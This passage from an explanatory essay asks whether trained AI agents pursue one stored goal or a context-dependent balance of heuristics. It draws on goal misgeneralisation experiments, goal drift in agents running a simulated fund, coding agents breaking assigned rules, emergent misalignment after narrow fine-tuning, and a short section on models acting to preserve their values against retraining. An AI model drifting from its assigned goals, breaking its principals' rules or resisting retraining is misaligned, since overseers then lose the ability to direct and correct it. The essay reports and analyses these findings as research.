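They also disagree about what happens as agents become more capable. Ruthenis expects the differences between contexts to disappear because a capable planner will compile its heuristics into one goal. Turner expects capable agents to have broader shards and better plans, with several shards still in control. The argument from search supports planning on varied tasks but doesn't establish how many goals the planner serves. The argument from money pumps supports consistency, but mainly where inconsistency leaves the agent worse off. If Ruthenis is right, more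 capable systems should reverse their preferences less often when only the setting changes. Better coordination among shards could have the same effect, so attributing a fall in reversals to a single encoded goal would also require evidence from inside the network.

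## What each account predicts when situations differ from training

A system guided by a balance of heuristics should behave differently from one with a single stored objective under distribution shift, when cues that favoured the same action throughout training start to favour different actions.

### Cheese against corner

A hypothetical agent steers a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the agent learned two heuristics. One bids for the cheese with a strength of 2 × exp(−*d*/5), where *d* is the distance to the cheese in squares. The other bids for the corner with a strength of 0.8, wherever the cheese is. Both bids favoured the same route in training, but the cheese is now elsewhere in the maze.

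The bids are equal when exp(−*d*/5) = 0.4, so *d* = 5 × ln 2.5, or about 4.6 squares. If the stronger bid always wins, the agent goes to cheese 4 squares away and ignores cheese 5 squares away. Neither heuristic changes between the two cases, though the agent may appear to have swapped one goal for another.

If the agent instead chooses by softmax, after dividing both bids by 0.2 to make the choice fairly sharp, its behaviour shifts by degrees:

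| Distance to cheese | Cheese bid | Corner bid | Chance of going to the cheese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 squares | 1.34 | 0.8 | 94% |
| 4 squares | 0.90 | 0.8 | 62% |
| 5 squares | 0.74 | 0.8 | 42% |
| 6 squares | 0.60 | 0.8 | 27% |
| 8 squares | 0.40 | 0.8 | 12% |

The bids cross at 5 × ln(cheese strength ÷ corner strength), so halving the cheese's strength or doubling the corner's should each bring the crossing about 3.5 squares closer.

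An agent whose represented objective is cheese would pursue the cheese whether it was 2 squares away or 20. It would stop only if it couldn't see the cheese or find a route, and then we would expect it to wander or get stuck.

An agent with a defended range might follow the two bids but never go more than 15 squares from the corner for the cheese. Moving the cheese a little would suggest a balance between the bids, while moving it a long way would suggest a firm attachment to the corner. Brighter cheese would move the crossing point if the agent were only balancing the bids, but it wouldn't move this limit.

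An agent with one objective can reproduce the table exactly. Suppose it values cheese at 2 and discounts the future, multiplying the value by exp(−1/5), or about 0.82, for each step of delay. Cheese *d* steps away is worth 2 × exp(−*d*/5). If going to the corner is worth 0.8, this agent makes all the same choices. But *d* must be the number of steps along the path, because only delay matters to this agent. A preference for cheese that *looks* near when the paths are equally long is therefore better evidence for a balance than a preference for cheese the agent can reach quickly.

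### Agents that ran past the coin

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent still acts competently after a distribution shift but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their version of the video game CoinRun, the agent started at the left of a level and had to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earned it a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

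An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. In a rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect practice at avoiding monsters and lava, so the coin itself seems to have had little or no influence on the trained agent's behaviour.

A little variety in training changed this. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it then went for coins wherever they were.

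Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top-right corner during training went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in regions of different sizes around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but the corner still influenced where they went until the region was quite large, even though it no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. A corner heuristic that keeps some strength as long as it often helps would easily explain this. However, the experiment compares separately trained agents, so it doesn't show one agent's behaviour changing gradually.

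Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in its small mazes, even an agent that moves at random usually reaches an object before time runs out, but takes 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. Researchers therefore have to measure skill as well as preference in such tests, or they may mistake a lack of skill for a new goal.

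Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a game that rewards opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. An agent that computed its actions from the objective "open chests", or even "own many keys", would have no reason to pursue keys it already had unless it misread the screen. A heuristic of moving towards anything that looks like a key explains this behaviour directly.

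Parts of the same training system can learn different things from the same reward. The critic trained alongside the CoinRun agent predicted high reward at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. If the agent had been planning with this critic, it would have stopped at the wall.

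Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal misgeneralisation compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the agent is following a rule with no goal. An agent that went to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the next would probably count as pursuing a reward in both, so the test doesn't distinguish between the accounts. Langosco and colleagues also say that agents can misgeneralise without having learned to search for the best plan.

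### Five thousand forks in the path

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern in the choices of one of these maze networks. In training, the cheese had been somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the route to it split from the route to the top-right corner at some square.

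The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used only three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The distances were the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. As each distance grew, the network became less likely to go to the cheese.

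With the same weights, the network competently pursues cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, and measurable features of the maze help to predict which. A balance among competing heuristics would produce this pattern. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context.

Mini and colleagues also found that cheese which looked near attracted the network more, even after they controlled for path length. An agent that only sought cheese and discounted later rewards shouldn't show this effect. The finding is the most interesting one for shard theory, but also the weakest. Path length and straight-line distance from fork to cheese have a correlation of 0.89, and leaving out straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. Across 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, a longer path always made cheese less attractive.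 A longer straight-line distance did so in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one. The researchers are confident that path length matters and more cautious about visual distance.

Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers the accuracy most, to 75.9 per cent. Once the path length is known, that distance should not affect a discounting cheese-seeker. It wouldn't affect the toy agent either, because its cheese bid depends only on how far away the cheese is. But a cheese heuristic that formed while cheese was always near the corner might well activate less when the cheese is somewhere unfamiliar.

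A fixed objective and poor perception could produce the same statistics. Suppose the network pursues only cheese, detects it less reliably in unfamiliar or distant places, and heads for the corner when it detects none because cheese used to be there. If it detected cheese 94 per cent of the time at 2 squares and 12 per cent at 8, its results would match the top and bottom rows of the table.

Changing how attractive the corner is could distinguish the toy balance from a short-sighted cheese-seeker. In the toy balance, halving the corner bid moves the crossing from 4.6 squares to 8.0. It should make no difference to a short-sighted cheese-seeker, because the corner is irrelevant once the agent has seen the cheese. Mini and colleagues didn't run this test, but they did find that the distance from the fork to the corner, taken alone, predicted no better than always guessing "cheese". That result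 is consistent with either a corner bid that is the same everywhere, as in the toy, or a corner with no pull of its own. Another test is to look inside the network for signs that it detected cheese it didn't go to, and Mini and colleagues did find activations that track the cheese.

### Goals given in words

These networks were small and played simple games. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models working as agents, which usually receive their goal in a *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the text they process. The model might use this stored, plainly worded target as a set point, or as one of many cues, in which case it would lose influence as other cues accumulate.

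*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agents then received news articles and stakeholder emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to change. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1, agents told to pursue profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, in which the goal was described as the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case.

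Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to switch goals. Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later. The longer the profit phase, the more the agents failed to switch back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64.

To test whether the prompt had lost influence simply because it was far back in the text, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one meaningless token. Most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of those replies. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically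 significant. In shard theory's terms, a heuristic for continuing as before would gain influence as examples accumulated.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. In this test, those two used the prompt's goal much as a thermostat uses its setting, whereas the previous agent's behavior swayed Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

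Some of this apparent drift may come from how a model interprets its instructions. After some takeovers, models put new money into shares that fit their goal but kept inherited shares that didn't. GPT-5 mini had trouble returning fully to its goal until the prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve it.

Menon and colleagues also had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Nearly every run followed one goal or the other perfectly. A balance can still produce this pattern if its choice rule is sharp. If we divide the toy agent's bids by 0.02 instead of 0.2, it goes to the cheese 99 per cent of the time at 4 squares and 4 per cent at 5. Copying earlier rounds also makes choices more extreme, since every round spent on one goal adds another example of pursuing it. This positive feedback drives behaviour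 away from the middle, whereas a lake's outflow brings the water level back.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for feedback of the lake's kind. They gave models a writing task with fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, and then asked at each turn for something that conflicted with the rules, such as a personal anecdote. At each turn they measured how far the model's word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. Divergence levelled off instead of growing without limit. They then fitted the equation

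change in divergence = *a* + *b* × current divergence

When *b* is negative, the resting level is −*a*/*b*. For the model LLaMA-3.1-8B, this level was 20.4, and 17.6 when the model received reminders of the rules along the way.

A negative *b* is weak evidence for a settling point, even though the pattern looks like one. If divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and *b* would be about −1 even with nothing pushing the model back. Without reminders, the estimates were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. With reminders, the estimate for LLaMA-3.1-8B was −2.44, which taken literally means that each departure from the resting level leads to one 44 per cent larger on the other side. These estimates are rough because the writing conversations had only eight turns. Reminders did not lower the estimated resting level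 for the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B, although in simulated customer-service conversations they reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent in all three models tested. The data show that drift can stay within bounds over a short conversation.

### When instructions oppose a learned value

The fund's agents had little obvious reason to care about profit or emissions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts in which training had probably given the model a preference. Coding agents received 12 tasks and a rule that put one value ahead of another, such as efficiency ahead of security. In some runs, the code included arguments against the rule in its comments.

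The agents broke rules that worked against security and privacy much more readily than rules that protected them. When GPT-5 mini was told to favour efficiency but saw comments urging security, it went from no violations at the start to breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. When it was told to pass on users' data without anonymising it, it complied fully until the comments argued for privacy, and then almost always disobeyed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy under pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 instead abandoned a privacy rule when comments argued for more useful data.

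Adding up bids gives this asymmetry. Suppose, using invented figures, that the written rule has a strength of 3, and that a learned leaning towards security and the comments each have a strength of 2. A rule against security wins by 3 to 2 without the comments, but loses by 4 to 3 when the comments favour security. A rule in favour of security wins by 5 to 2 even when the comments oppose it.

An agent with one objective could do the same, though, because the comments contain information. Some warned that auditors had found a serious breach and that the company could face large fines. An agent that had always wanted to avoid harm would reasonably change its behaviour on learning this. To provide evidence for a balance rather than a single objective, an experiment would need comments that make a value more prominent without telling the agent anything new about the consequences.

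GPT-5 mini also broke a rule in favour of convenience increasingly often when no comments opposed it. A second model checked the transcripts for deliberate violations and did not find matching ones, so the agent may just have failed to follow the rule, like the mouse that can't see the cheese.

### One ranking or many

If an agent has a single objective, it should rank outcomes the same way however it is asked. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were less likely to have circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), and in the largest the probability was below 1 per cent. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The paper concludes that coherent value systems emerge as models get larger.

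This is evidence of consistency, but a balance among heuristics could also produce a consistent ranking if every question has the same format, because the same heuristics may be about equally active each time. The test has to vary the setting as well as the outcomes.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines surveys that claim to find a language model's cultural values. It tests whether the results hold when the survey's design changes, whether a model's agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. It concludes that such surveys have significant limitations. The paper studies cultural attitudes, not trade-offs between outcomes, so its conclusion doesn't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*.

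Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test Mazeika and colleagues' claim more closely in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable, which gave them 100 usable "ladders". They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. As the version improves, a coherent model should choose it at least as often as before. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences met this condition. Yet the models could recognise the order of the versions, since they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly.

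Context-dependent heuristics would explain this, because each new alternative can activate different ones. But part of it may be noise. If a model's true chances of choosing two neighbouring versions were 50 and 60 per cent, then in 20 independent trials of each, the better version would be chosen less often about one time in five. Ajavi and colleagues reduced the randomness in the models' answers and report that most choices were nearly unanimous, so noise is unlikely to explain all the dips.

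A more serious flaw in their score is that a model can pass without responding to how good an outcome is. If it rejects every version of the outcome, its acceptance rate never falls as the outcome improves. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its average choices changed very little from the worst version to the best. Some of what the score counts as coherence may therefore be insensitivity to the outcome.

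If Ruthenis is right that capable planners compile one goal, coherence should rise with capability. In the GPT-5.4 family it didn't rise steadily with size:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped all three models, as expected if reasoning lets a model reconcile its leanings. But it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. It also helped least where coherence was worst. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 improved from 56 to 90 per cent on questions about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion, so if reasoning compiles a single goal, it made little progress there.

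### What "settling point" adds to "contextual policy"

Nearly all of these results fit the claim that trained agents have *contextual policies*, meaning that what they pursue depends on the situation. That claim rules out very little, so calling the policy a settling point is useful only if it predicts something more specific.

The best candidate prediction concerns cues that always occurred together in training. The split of strength between them should depend on the speed and order of learning, as with the light and the tone under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. This split can be seen only when the cues appear separately, as when Langosco and colleagues' agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent's preference for yellow would make sense if it had learned about colour faster than shape, but Langosco and colleagues didn't measure the speed of learning, so this is an explanation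 after the fact.

A proper test would give two agents the same experiences in opposite orders. Suppose each agent has 30 trials with yellow lines and 30 trials where the line's colour is new every time, which leaves shape as the only reliable cue in those trials. The learning rate is 0.3 for colour and 0.1 for shape. Afterwards, each agent chooses between a yellow gem and a line in a colour it has never seen, using the same softmax as the toy mouse.

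| Order of training | Strength of yellow | Strength of line shape | Chance of choosing the gem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New colours first, then yellow | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1% |
| Yellow first, then new colours | 0.75 | 0.97 | 25% |

Both agents have seen the same objects, and "go to lines" fits everything they saw, while "go to yellow" doesn't. If training finds the objective that best fits the whole record, both agents should nearly always choose the line. It wouldn't help a defender of represented objectives to say that the early trials fixed the objective and later ones failed to change it, because an agent that had settled on yellow should choose the gem almost every time, instead of one time in four.

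Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule alone, only the total strength settles. The split between yellow and shape also settles if training includes weight decay. If both agents kept training only on yellow lines, and decay removed 1 per cent of each strength per trial, both would end up at about 0.73 for yellow and 0.24 for shape. Once the totals had evened out, the difference between the agents would halve about every 69 trials.

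The comparison therefore predicts that the order of training should have a lasting effect if nothing acts on the split, and an effect that fades if decay acts on it. "Contextual policy" predicts neither. A deep network may not follow the rule, because its features change as it learns. None of the experiments described here varied the order of training while keeping its content the same, but the small mazes with coloured shapes could be used to test this with little compute.

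## Whether disturbed values return, and what a return shows

If a company changes a model's values by retraining it and the old values later return, the model may have defended them, or they may have returned passively. *Defence* is active opposition to a disturbance, beyond what passive balancing would produce. Weight decay, for example, would gradually make two agents that learned the same things in opposite orders more alike, though neither resists being different. Physiologists also have to distinguish defence from passive return when a dieter's weight recovers, as it did for the person who ate 12, then 9, then 12 MJ a day, because either process can restore it.

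### Three tests of defence

Speakman and colleagues compare how real people's bodies behave with how a purely passive body would. We can draw three tests from this comparison. The opposition test is whether a body changes less during a disturbance than a passive one would. The speed test is whether it returns faster than a passive one would once the disturbance ends. The level test is whether it still ends up at its old level after a permanent change in the environment.

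All three require predicting what a passive body would do. Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, in *Body weight regulation models in humans*, describe a 1995 study in which people overate for six weeks and then ate as they liked for another six. They lost an average of 55 per cent of the weight they had gained. If a passive body takes a year to lose half the gain after returning to its old diet, it would have lost only about 8 per cent in six weeks. Even the controller from the earlier equations, which works four times as fast, would have removed only 27 per cent. So these people probably ate less than they had before the overeating or burned more energy, although some of the gain may have been water, which the body can lose quickly.

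Passing the tests would establish active feedback, but not a stored target.

### The Minnesota experiment

The best-known data come from the Minnesota Starvation Experiment, which Ancel Keys and his colleagues ran at the end of the Second World War. According to *Collateral fattening in body composition autoregulation* (Dulloo, Miles-Chan and Schutz, 2018), young men of normal weight ate normally for 12 weeks and then very little for 24. They lost about 25 per cent of their weight, including 70 per cent of their fat. The experimenters still limited their food for the next 12 weeks, then let them eat as much as they wanted for the last 8. *How dieting might make some fatter* (Jacquet, Schutz and colleagues, 2020) reports that 32 men completed the limited refeeding, but only 12 went on to the unrestricted phase, which is the most informative part of the experiment.

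During starvation the men's weight levelled off, as a passive model predicts. The size of the loss is weak evidence about whether their bodies opposed it, because the study was designed to produce a similar percentage loss in every man. Their metabolism is better evidence, because it fell further than their lighter bodies could explain. A passive body would save only the energy that the lost tissue used to burn. The men's metabolism was still low after the 12 weeks of limited refeeding, and the extra fall was larger in men who were missing more fat.

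When the limits ended, a passive body would have gone back to its old diet and regained only about 23 per cent of the lost weight in 20 weeks, again assuming that regaining half takes a year. Instead, the men overate heavily for several weeks and ended up with more weight and fat than before the experiment, so they clearly passed the speed test. But Speakman and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which the men's psychological and biological reactions to being kept from food mattered as much as the missing tissue.

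A body with a single passively balanced store would approach its old weight and stop there. Dulloo and colleagues think the men overshot because their lean tissue recovered more slowly than their fat, and they kept overeating while lean tissue was missing. Jacquet and colleagues give a formula for the excess:

excess fat = (lean share of weight lost ÷ lean share of weight regained − 1) × weight lost

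Suppose a man loses 17 kg, of which 70 per cent, or 11.9 kg, is lean tissue. If only 57 per cent of what he regains is lean, he must regain 20.9 kg to replace the lean tissue, which leaves him with 3.9 kg more fat than he started with. The men in the experiment had an average excess of 4 kg, with a range from 0 to 9. At the end, all but one of the 12 still had less lean tissue than at the start. Someone who measured only their fat would have seen it pass its old level and might have concluded that nothing was being defended.

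### When the food supply changes

The Minnesota men went back to plentiful food, so the experiment doesn't include a level test. The closest thing to one is the rise in weight across whole populations as food became cheaper, richer and easier to get. Worldwide, the share of adults with obesity rose from 4.6 per cent in 1980 to 14.0 per cent in 2019. An expert group in the UK found an average gain of 6.7 kg over ten years.

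Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues also compare Pima Indians in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico with those in the United States. Body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) ranges from about 16 to 36 in the Mexican group and from about 16 to 70 in the US group. Only the upper end differs much, as one would expect if bodies defend a lower limit much more firmly than an upper one.

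This evidence rules out a single level that every body holds in any environment, but not a weaker defence. In the earlier equations, extra food makes a body heavier with or without the controller, though it gains less with the controller. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how much more people would eat if their bodies did not resist weight gain, and Müller and colleagues say that researchers can't confidently measure even what people actually eat.

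Tempting food can also hide the body's defence against an energy deficit. In a 2024 study, people spent a day either fasting or eating enough to match the energy they burned. The next day they ate freely from vending machines with 40 kinds of food, and they ate as much after the normal day as after the fast. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues therefore recommend bland food for such experiments. Strong training pressure could similarly hide a network's weak defence of its values.

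### What would count as a return in a network

Frozen weights can't return to an earlier state, so every claim of a return concerns either renewed training or behaviour within one conversation, such as the bounded drift that Dongre and colleagues measured. Researchers usually undo a change by training the model on examples of the old behaviour, which is more like tube-feeding a thin rat until it is fat again than letting a dieter eat freely. To do the equivalent of letting the dieter eat freely, they would have to stop the training that changed the network's values and continue training on unrelated material.

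The kind of training matters too. Most of the experiments below use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a network learns to reproduce fixed example answers. Its own answers don't affect what it learns from, just as a tube-fed rat's appetite doesn't affect what it eats. The network therefore can't protect its values by choosing its answers strategically, and any opposition must lie in how readily its weights and behaviour change. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure scores the network's own answers, so its behaviour can affect how it changes.

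### Reversion towards pretraining

During *pretraining*, language models learn to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then fine-tune them on much less data, partly to make them safe and helpful. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models show *elasticity*, a tendency to revert to their pretrained behaviour.

In one experiment, they split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones (forwards) and later copies to imitate earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss, or prediction error, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. For one model the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, but in the closest case it was 0.1719 and 0.1721.

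This is a rough opposition test, because moving a model away from its pretrained state seems harder than moving it back towards that state. But the target answers differed between the two directions, and some answers are easier to predict than others whatever state the model starts in. Subtracting the lowest loss that any model could achieve on each set of answers could correct for this.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, such as unsafe answers. Separate models scored the responses. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower than the others'. Scores dropped sharply and then declined more slowly, and the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

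A passive system would drop more steeply from a higher start, just as a lake far above its resting level drains faster than one just above it. It is harder to explain why the models that started higher ended up below the others, because if two lakes differ only in their starting level, the gap between them shrinks but the higher one never falls below the lower. Something else must differ between the models, though it need not be a defence. For example, a model that has seen more safe answers may distinguish safe from unsafe more sharply, so that a little unsafe training reverses its preference more easily. Training on the negative examples also lowers the scores directly, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is reverting to its pretrained state or learning to be unsafe.

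Ji and colleagues' own explanation is passive, even though they describe models as resisting. They treat a model as a compressed record of all its training data. When a small new dataset disturbs this record, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

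size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it = the same for each dataset

If a model were trained on 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, new data would disturb its fit to the safety data 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Its safe behaviour would weaken first, and the model would seem to be returning to a preferred state. But no part of the model would need to store that state as a target or measure the distance from it.

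The theorem behind elasticity assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together. In practice, developers fine-tune after pretraining, and the data used most recently may have more influence than its volume suggests. Because of the cost, Ji and colleagues haven't systematically tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in general. After they trained GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with several other datasets and with reinforcement learning.

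Shard theory can accommodate this if the training strengthened heuristics that many situations activate. Wang and colleagues found features inside the network that correspond to "misaligned personas", including a toxic one that was especially influential. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) changed the strength of individual features in open models. This raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. On the leading account, the personas form during pretraining and fine-tuning only amplifies them. If so, it might take little training to weaken them again.

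The starting model seems to affect the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules and found no strong cases in which a model learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned overall. This suggests that the data and the starting model matter more than the path training takes.

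The misalignment is much worse on some questions than on others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and thirteen datasets, shows that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can be misaligned in different ways. Training that changed several heuristics by different amounts would explain this more naturally than training that reversed a single objective, although a model with one objective could also express it unevenly if it misjudged some situations.

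The same finding makes recovery harder to establish, because a model whose misalignment rate returns to normal may still differ from the original. Similarly, a man in the Minnesota starvation experiment could return to his old weight with more fat and less muscle than before.

### How quickly the change reverses

Wang and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred benign examples. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same effect in both directions. Misaligned models quickly returned to their baseline when trained on benign answers, and models with extra safety training did so when trained on unsafe ones. A few training steps removed most of the misalignment. The length of the first training stage made no difference, as one would expect if that stage had soon reached its own resting level.

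These models seem to pass the speed test easily, but Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that the speed may depend on a superficial feature of the data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. During training, they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another model judged the answers. The model became misaligned during the first round of risky advice, recovered within about 40 safe examples, and stayed aligned through the second round. A physiologist who saw this pattern in a body might suspect that the body had learned to resist.

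Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. They used only one model and mainly one dataset, though they saw similar trends with medical advice. The other experiments that found rapid reversals need the same control, although this result doesn't prove that length explains those reversals.

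They also found that the *gradients*, which determine the size and direction of each update, were larger during risky training than during safe training, and suggested that the model might be resisting misalignment. This also has a passive explanation. Gradients tend to be large when a model's predictions are far from its training examples, and earlier safety training would move its predictions further from risky answers. Longer safe answers could also have made the gradients smaller, since averaging over more words reduces noise.

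Rao and colleagues' training method gives another reason for caution. They froze the original network and trained only a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*, so setting the adapter to zero would have restored the original model completely. If weight decay gradually shrank such an adapter while the training data contained nothing relevant to values, the old values would return passively. The frozen weights would determine which values the model ended up with, but no mechanism would compare its current values with the old ones.

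Training on unrelated material would better test whether values return by themselves. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a set of experiments close to this, which tried to reverse misalignment by training models on a narrow task that exercised a particular capability. This worked for two datasets that had damaged the capability, but had no effect on misalignment from bad medical advice, which had improved the capability. If models generally tended to return to their old values once harmful training stopped, the medical case should have shown at least some recovery.

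Misalignment can come back too. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to prevent it by penalising changes to certain internal features during harmful fine-tuning. Misalignment re-emerged when that training went on for longer, though blocking more features reduced it further. The harmful examples were still pushing the model towards misalignment, and it could have learned the same behaviour through features that the penalty did not cover, so the return does not necessarily show that the model was defending a misaligned state.

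### Acting to prevent a change

Researchers have also observed some models acting to preserve their current values when told about retraining. This would be better evidence of defence than a quick recovery, because a system in passive balance does not predict an update and act to avoid it. The models' actions would count as opposition during the disturbance if they made the models' values change less. Otherwise, the models would have tried to defend their values and failed.

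Even if a model successfully resisted change, that would not show what caused the resistance. As with the tidying robot, the cause could be one represented objective or several planning shards. It could also be a fairly simple heuristic, since the model might have learned from stories about AI that AIs resist when someone threatens to change them.

A model that resists one update in one setting could have either a single objective or several shards. To tell which, researchers would have to try several different updates in several settings and see which ones the model resists.

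### Which tests researchers have run

Researchers have run partial versions of the opposition and speed tests on networks. Ji and colleagues tested opposition by comparing training in two directions, and Rao and colleagues tested it by measuring gradients, but a passive network could also produce both results. Several groups have measured how quickly values return under corrective training, but none compared their result with the speed expected of a passive network, so it is still unclear what would count as fast.

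None of these experiments includes a level test. Bringing misaligned models back to their baseline with benign data doesn't count as one, because that data itself pushes them towards the baseline. To run a level test, researchers would need to apply lasting pressure to a model's values and see where those values settled.

To predict how a value would recover through passive balancing alone, researchers could study a habit that the model has no apparent reason to defend, such as British spelling. They could first check that a standard amount of contrary training weakens the habit about as much as it weakens a value like honesty. They could then disturb both equally, continue training on unrelated text with a few examples that oppose each, and match the lengths of the answers. If both settled at about the same distance from where they started, the model would have shown no special defence of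 honesty. If honesty recovered faster and settled closer to its old level, simple passive balancing would not be enough to explain the difference.

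## What interpretability can find if no single goal is stored

Even if a value recovered faster than passive balancing allows, the cause could be feedback without a target. To show that a network stores a target, researchers have to find that target and change it. Physiologists have not managed to do this for body weight. *Interpretability* is the study of how a network's weights and activations produce its behaviour. *Goal detection* is the attempt to work out what a network pursues from those weights and activations.

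### What researchers would have to find

To show that a robot has the represented objective of reaching its dock, researchers need to find an encoding of that objective that is separate from the robot's information about its surroundings. An encoding of the dock's position isn't enough, because a robot that avoided the dock would need one too. They also need to show that the robot compares the objective with the outcomes it predicts and acts on the result. Finally, changing the encoding from "dock" to "window" should make the robot head for the window from any room, at any battery level, and by routes it never took in training.

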